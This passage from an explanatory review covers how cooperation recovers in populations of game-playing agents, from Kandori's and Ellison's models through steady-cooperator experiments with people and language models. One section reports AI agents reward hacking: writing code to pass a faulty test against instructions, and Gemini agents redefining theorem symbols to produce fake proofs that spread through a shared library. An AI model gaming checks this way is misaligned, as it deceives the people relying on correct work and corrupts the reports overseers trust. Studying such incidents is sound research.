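The design may also explain the partial recovery. Agents could see only the last 15 seconds of changes. With a 20-second delay, an agent's own defection had dropped out of its history by the time the partner's retaliation took effect, so the agent could not connect the two. A 60-second game also leaves little time for retaliation to build up when each reply takes 20 seconds. A longer game or history window might therefore remove the recovery.

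The researchers ran only ten trials for each delay and gave every agent the same highly agreeable, careless and anxious personality. They attribute the agents' tendency to return to cooperation soon after a defection partly to that agreeableness, so agents with other personalities might behave differently. The results also describe the last 20 seconds of games that started fresh, so they do not show how delay affects recovery after a collapse.

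An agent that offers to cooperate over a slow connection could still misread the result in a similar way. If it expects an answer within one round and the answer takes five, it will withdraw the offer before a willing partner's response arrives. The partner then sees its own cooperation met with defection. If the record included the time of each move and the known delay, both agents could work out which move the other was answering.

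## Can a few steady cooperators turn a whole population around?

An agent with a fixed partner can offer cooperation and wait for that partner to respond, but when agents keep changing partners, the response often goes to a different agent. Distrust spreads the same way, because an agent that has just met a defector may defect on its next, uninvolved partner. A few agents that keep cooperating after a partner defects on them might stop this spread, depending on how the others respond.

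### How one defection reaches everyone

In 1992, the economist Michihiro Kandori studied players who never recognise each other and who all cooperate until somebody defects on them, after which they defect on everyone forever. One defector turns its partner into a second, and those two turn two more. If 100 players form new random pairs every round, about 8 are defecting after three rounds, about 49 after six and nearly all after nine.

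Kandori showed that fear of such a chain reaction can keep everybody cooperating if players care enough about the future and lose enough by cooperating with a defector. But the threat works slowly in a large population, because the first defector keeps meeting players who are still cooperating. With the same payoffs, w has to be at least 0.5 for the threat to be enough in a pair, and about 0.89 among 100 strangers.

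Strangers could instead copy whatever their last partner did. Each defection then causes exactly one defection in the next round, so the number of defections never changes. A single mistaken defection circulates forever, and a population in which everyone defects stays that way.

### A shared signal to stop punishing

The economist Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 how to end the punishment in a population like Kandori's. After each round, all players see the same random number. If it falls within an agreed range, they all go back to cooperating, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Nobody has to forgive a particular partner or find out who defected first. The signal resembles a restart, except that players know about it from the beginning and can't predict when it will come.

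A signal that ends the punishment also makes the threat of punishment more believable. A very patient player who has met a defector might prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection, which would weaken the punishment. That player has less reason to do so if the punishment will end anyway. But if the signal comes too often, the punishment no longer deters defection. At w = 0.99, the signal could end the punishment after each round with a probability of about 9 per cent, because 0.99 × 0.91 is about 0.90, just above the 0.89 needed for deterrence. At w = 0.9, that probability would have to be close to zero.

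The signal only works if every agent sees it at the same moment and knows what it means, and if no agent can influence it. An operator that runs all the agents could put it in every prompt. Agents with different owners would need a source that none of them controls, such as a random number that a public body publishes at fixed times. Even then, one agent that misses the signal will keep defecting, and within about nine rounds nearly every agent will be defecting again. A single permanent defector would cause the same collapse after every signal.

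### What steady cooperators can absorb

Steady cooperators can't help Kandori's players, who never return to cooperation once they have met a defection. Steady cooperators are much more effective among players who copy their last partner. A defector that meets a steady cooperator will cooperate in the next round, and the steady cooperator doesn't pass the defection on, so each such meeting permanently removes one defection. Each population in the table has 100 players, and all except the steady cooperators start out defecting.

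| Steady cooperators | Rounds until nine tenths of the defection has gone | Times each is exploited in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 113 | 49 |
| 10 | about 22 | 9 |
| 20 | about 10 | 4 |

Having more steady cooperators speeds up the recovery and spreads the losses among more agents. With ten, each loses one point in each of nine rounds compared with defecting, and gains two points in each remaining round.

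Real populations would be harder to turn around. If one agent always defects, about eight others will be defecting in any given round, even with ten steady cooperators. Agents that care only about points would also stop copying, because defecting always earns more when strangers meet for a single round. People also copy only weakly. In Galbiati and colleagues' experiment, people were 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their last partner had cooperated. At that strength, making a tenth of the population steady cooperators would raise cooperation among the rest by only about one percentage point.

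### Twenty days of ten-round games

Steady cooperators have more influence when each partnership lasts several rounds, because they can reward a partner that cooperates and stop rewarding one that doesn't. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) followed 94 people over 20 weekdays. Each day they played 20 ten-round games, each with a new anonymous partner. In each round, each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 7 and the other earned 1.

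Because everyone knew which round was the last, players had a reason to defect just before their partners did. The first defection came earlier each day for about seven days, but then this stopped. Overall cooperation never fell below 84 per cent.

To find the steady cooperators, the researchers matched each player's moves in every game to one of eleven strategies. In ten of these, the player cooperates up to a chosen round and then defects. In the other, the player never defects first. Of the 94 players, 36 followed this never-defect-first strategy in at least 80 per cent of their games from day 7 onwards. In a survey afterwards, 33 of those 36 said they had cooperated for as long as their partners did and had resisted defecting first, as did five other players. Steady cooperators retaliated when a partner defected, but they gave the next partner a fresh start.

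The steady cooperators earned about as much as everyone else on the first day and less on every day after that. A steady cooperator whose partner defected in round 9 ended the game with 44 points, and the partner with 50. If all the other players had defected from round 9, the steady cooperators would have averaged 46.4 points a game and the others 47.6. Some players who began as cooperators gave up. One said they saw their daily bonus fall and then defected in the last round, later in the ninth and finally in the eighth.

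Mao and colleagues then simulated 100 players, some of them steady cooperators and the rest learners that chose whatever seemed to earn most. With no steady cooperators, defection began earlier and earlier over successive games until it reached the first round. With 40 per cent, this shift stopped while defection still began near the end of the game, as it had with people, and cooperation remained stable for at least 4,000 games. The threshold between these outcomes was about 10 per cent steady cooperators.

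The payoffs explain that figure. Suppose everyone except the steady cooperators defects from round 1, and a player is deciding whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what the player would earn in a ten-round game.

| Player's plan | Partner is a steady cooperator | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the partner defects or round 10 arrives, then defect | 52 | 28 |
| Defect from the start | 34 | 30 |

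Cooperating gains a player 18 points with a steady cooperator and loses 2 with a defector, so it is the better choice when more than 2 partners in 20, or 10 per cent, are steady cooperators. This is a tipping share, like the one for tit for tat. By this calculation, the same share would also be enough to revive a population that had collapsed completely, as long as the others knew the steady cooperators were there. But they might not notice, because a player that always defects sees a steady cooperator cooperate once and then retaliate, and could easily mistake it for a player that had planned to defect in round 2.

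Neither the participants nor the simulated learners started from a collapse. The participants began with unusually high cooperation, above 80 per cent in the opening rounds, and could have guessed that they would meet the same people again over the 20 days. The experiment shows that a large minority can stop a decline, but not that it can reverse one, since the cooperation lost in the last rounds of each game never came back.

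### Steady cooperators among language models

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, ran a small version of this experiment with language models. Five copies of a model each repeatedly played ten rounds with every other copy, but could not recognise one another from one set of games to the next. In some groups, only two of the five had instructions to act as steady cooperators, which meant treating an occasional defection as a mistake, retaliating briefly at most and then trying to restore cooperation. In other groups, all five copies or none had these instructions. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

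| Model | Ordinary copies, compared with a group with no steady cooperators | Steady cooperators, compared with a group made up only of them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +12 | −19 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +1 | −12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 | −6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −9 | −24 |

The first three are reasoning models, and two of them clearly cooperated more when steady cooperators were present. Llama and Gemma cooperated less. Gemma's steady cooperators also became much less cooperative themselves, perhaps because each brief retaliation prompted another. These are only five small models, so the split between reasoning models and the others may not hold for other models. A reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the best total score made Qwen more cooperative and delayed its first defection, but had little effect on Llama.

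Program-controlled contributors had a more consistent effect in a group game. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a public goods game in which each contributed token returned 0.3 tokens to every agent. Zero, one or two of the ten were programs that always contributed everything they had, and the rest ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In the baseline estimates, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round with no program, stayed nearly level with one, and rose by about 1 point a round with two. Showing agents each other's individual contributions worked about as well as adding one program.

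Hu and colleagues also argue that the programs made the other agents more inclined to free-ride, because with two programs present the agents contributed less than they expected from the rest. Part of that gap arises because the programs raise the average of the others' contributions. If eight agents each contribute 60 per cent and two programs contribute everything, each agent's nine groupmates contribute 69 per cent on average. The agent then falls 9 points short of them without having changed its behaviour.

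After ten rounds, the researchers moved each agent to a single-round game with nine strangers and no program. Each agent kept only its own summary of its beliefs. Agents from groups with generous programs were generally no more generous than those from groups without them. How much they gave depended mainly on the model. Gemini still contributed a lot, DeepSeek about four tokens out of ten, and GPT-4.1 very little. The one exception was that GPT-4.1 gave about two tokens more than otherwise expected after a game with two programs and visible contributions.

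That was a severe test because it removed the programs, the familiar partners and any future rounds all at once. An agent that contributes only when it expects something back has no reason to contribute in such a game. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the same agents would have kept cooperating if they had gone on playing together without the programs.

### Adding cooperators after the fall

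In all these experiments, the steady cooperators were present from the first round, so they could only prevent a collapse. No published experiment appears to have added steady cooperators to a population of language-model agents after it had fallen into defection. The nearest result is about opinions. De Marzo and colleagues shifted a population of 50 agents by adding 35 stubborn ones, which is far more than a few.

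An experimenter could let cooperation collapse in several groups, then replace some members with steady cooperators. Other groups should receive ordinary new members at the same point, because any new members may raise cooperation by making the game seem like a fresh start. Removing the steady cooperators later would show whether the rest of the group had recovered or was only responding to them.

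### Groups that suffer a shock

Several recent experiments test how a group that is already cooperating responds to a disturbance. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had twelve agents play a public goods game in groups of four. After either ten or twenty rounds, they replaced four of the twelve with newcomers whose prompts described contributing one or two tokens out of ten as normal. Five rounds after the later replacement, the newcomers and the remaining agents were contributing almost the same amount, but some of the difference remained after the earlier one.

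Here the steady members outnumbered the newcomers by two to one, and the researchers told the newcomers in their prompts that they could adjust to the group. So the test is closer to teaching newcomers a custom than to winning over hardened defectors. Groups recovered best when members could discuss their contributions before making them. They also kept recovering, though less smoothly, when the researchers removed the highest-rated agents instead of random ones.

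In *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) placed 40 agents on a network where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. Each agent had a tendency to cooperate, which a formula updated after every step. Neighbours' behaviour counted for 40 per cent of the update, the agent's own earnings for 35 per cent, and advice from a language model for 25 per cent. At step 30, the researchers set the tendency of six agents to zero. Cooperation returned to about its earlier level within eight steps. When only the language model's advice updated the tendencies, cooperation levelled off at 55 per cent and did not change after the six agents were reset to zero.

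Much of that recovery comes from the formula, which raises an agent's tendency to cooperate whenever the agent earns well, even by defecting. A defector that exploits all its neighbours gets 5 points from each, which the formula turns into a target of 92 per cent cooperation. A payoff-seeking agent would instead learn to keep defecting. Even with this formula, the population could withstand a shock to 15 per cent of agents but not to 30 per cent, and repeated shocks did more harm than one large shock. In runs without a shock, populations whose average tendency to cooperate started below about 35 per cent stayed at low cooperation.

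Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared people with GPT-4 agents in a shared orchard where a program over-harvested throughout and apples were also suddenly lost. A tree died when someone took its last apple, which people tended to leave and the GPT-4 agents tended to take. The GPT-4 groups had usually used up everything before 250 steps, so the researchers then ran games four times as long with people only. Restraint can't help once the trees are gone, so steady cooperators in such a setting have to act before the collapse.

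### When cheating is what spreads

Agents can copy misconduct as readily as cooperation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, but some cheated by writing code to get past it, which the instructions forbade. When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

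Once the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only legitimate work. In another experiment, a reviewing agent rejected almost every cheat, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over successive rounds after Vaid planted a first cheat.

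Cheating on a test differs from defecting on a partner because it harms whoever wanted working code, not the teammates. The agents that copied a cheat had also learned a trick, whereas Kandori's players defect to punish someone. But the study gives a reason to doubt that misconduct stops when the reward for it does. If defection spreads in a similar way, agents that have seen it succeed may keep defecting after an operator removes the reward.

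Some agents resisted cheating. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, and that warnings from honest agents limited the spread of cheating in the large networks. A few agents of a reliable model might therefore act as steady cooperators among less reliable ones, especially if they warn others as well as set an example.

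Warnings alone did not stop the cheating among 100 Gemini agents proving mathematical theorems for Google DeepMind (The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). One agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that the statement became trivially true. Its fake proofs went into a shared library alongside real ones, and other agents reused them. According to tbreak, the swarm "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents checked the fakes, warned others or stopped work in protest, but they had no tools to enforce the rules. The researchers, quoted in Import AI (2026), describe honest agents that gave up after cheats repeatedly beat their genuine proofs.

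It can be hard to tell from such incidents whether agents led each other to cheat or were already inclined to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes this point about a swarm that shared exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments are stronger evidence of influence because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

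### Choosing partners

If agents can choose their partners, steady cooperators can find each other and avoid exploitation. This protects cooperation in a population where most agents defect, but it also keeps the cooperators away from the agents they might win over. Among players who copy their last partner, defection decreases only when a defector meets a steady cooperator. If ten steady cooperators in a population of 100 deal only with each other, the other 90 keep defecting forever. If one in five of their meetings is with an outsider, 90% of the defection disappears in about 100 rounds, compared with 22 when everyone meets at random. The steady cooperators are exploited just as often in total as they are with random meetings, but they earn 3 points in most of those rounds.

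Partner choice also affects agents that want to reform. Muralidharan and colleagues let agents rate their groupmates, and agents with good ratings had more influence on who joined which group. The ratings identified low contributors, who then got worse access to groups, but this corrected their next contributions by only an estimated 0.07 tokens. Discussion added another 0.39 tokens. In a discussion, an agent hears what the others expect, which it may not learn from losing good partners.

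Under this scoring, agents were slow to regain a good reputation. Each tie between two agents started at 1. A fully negative rating lowered it by 0.8 and a fully positive one raised it by 0.2, so it took four good rounds to make up for one bad one. Agents whose average fell below 0.15 could be permanently excluded, but fewer than 1 per cent were. A system designed for recovery could keep some randomly assigned meetings, ideally with small stakes, so that an agent with a bad record can show that it has changed.

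### Populations of copies

Populations of AI agents can be far more uniform than human ones, since an operator may run hundreds of copies of one model with the same instructions. A model of crowds that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows how this uniformity affects the spread of cooperation. Suppose that each of 100 agents cooperates once a certain number of others do, and that these thresholds run from 0 to 99. The agent with a threshold of 0 cooperates anyway, which is enough for the agent with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 cooperate. If every agent is instead a copy with a threshold of 30, none of them cooperates until 30 steady cooperators are added, and then they all do.

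Recovery is therefore harder to start in a uniform population, but once started it may happen all at once. Cooperation can also collapse all at once. Mixing models with different thresholds would make a gradual recovery more likely, but it would also let a decline start with the least cooperative model and spread to the rest.

Copies of the same model can behave differently because of chance and different experiences. The DeepMind agents all ran on Gemini, yet some cheated, some protested and most never noticed the cheating. But an operator can change every copy's instructions at the same time, which could work like Ellison's signal. In tests by Pal and colleagues, one added sentence made all five models cooperate after mutual defection, but a different sentence made three of them defect almost every time. An operator could send either sentence to every copy just as quickly.
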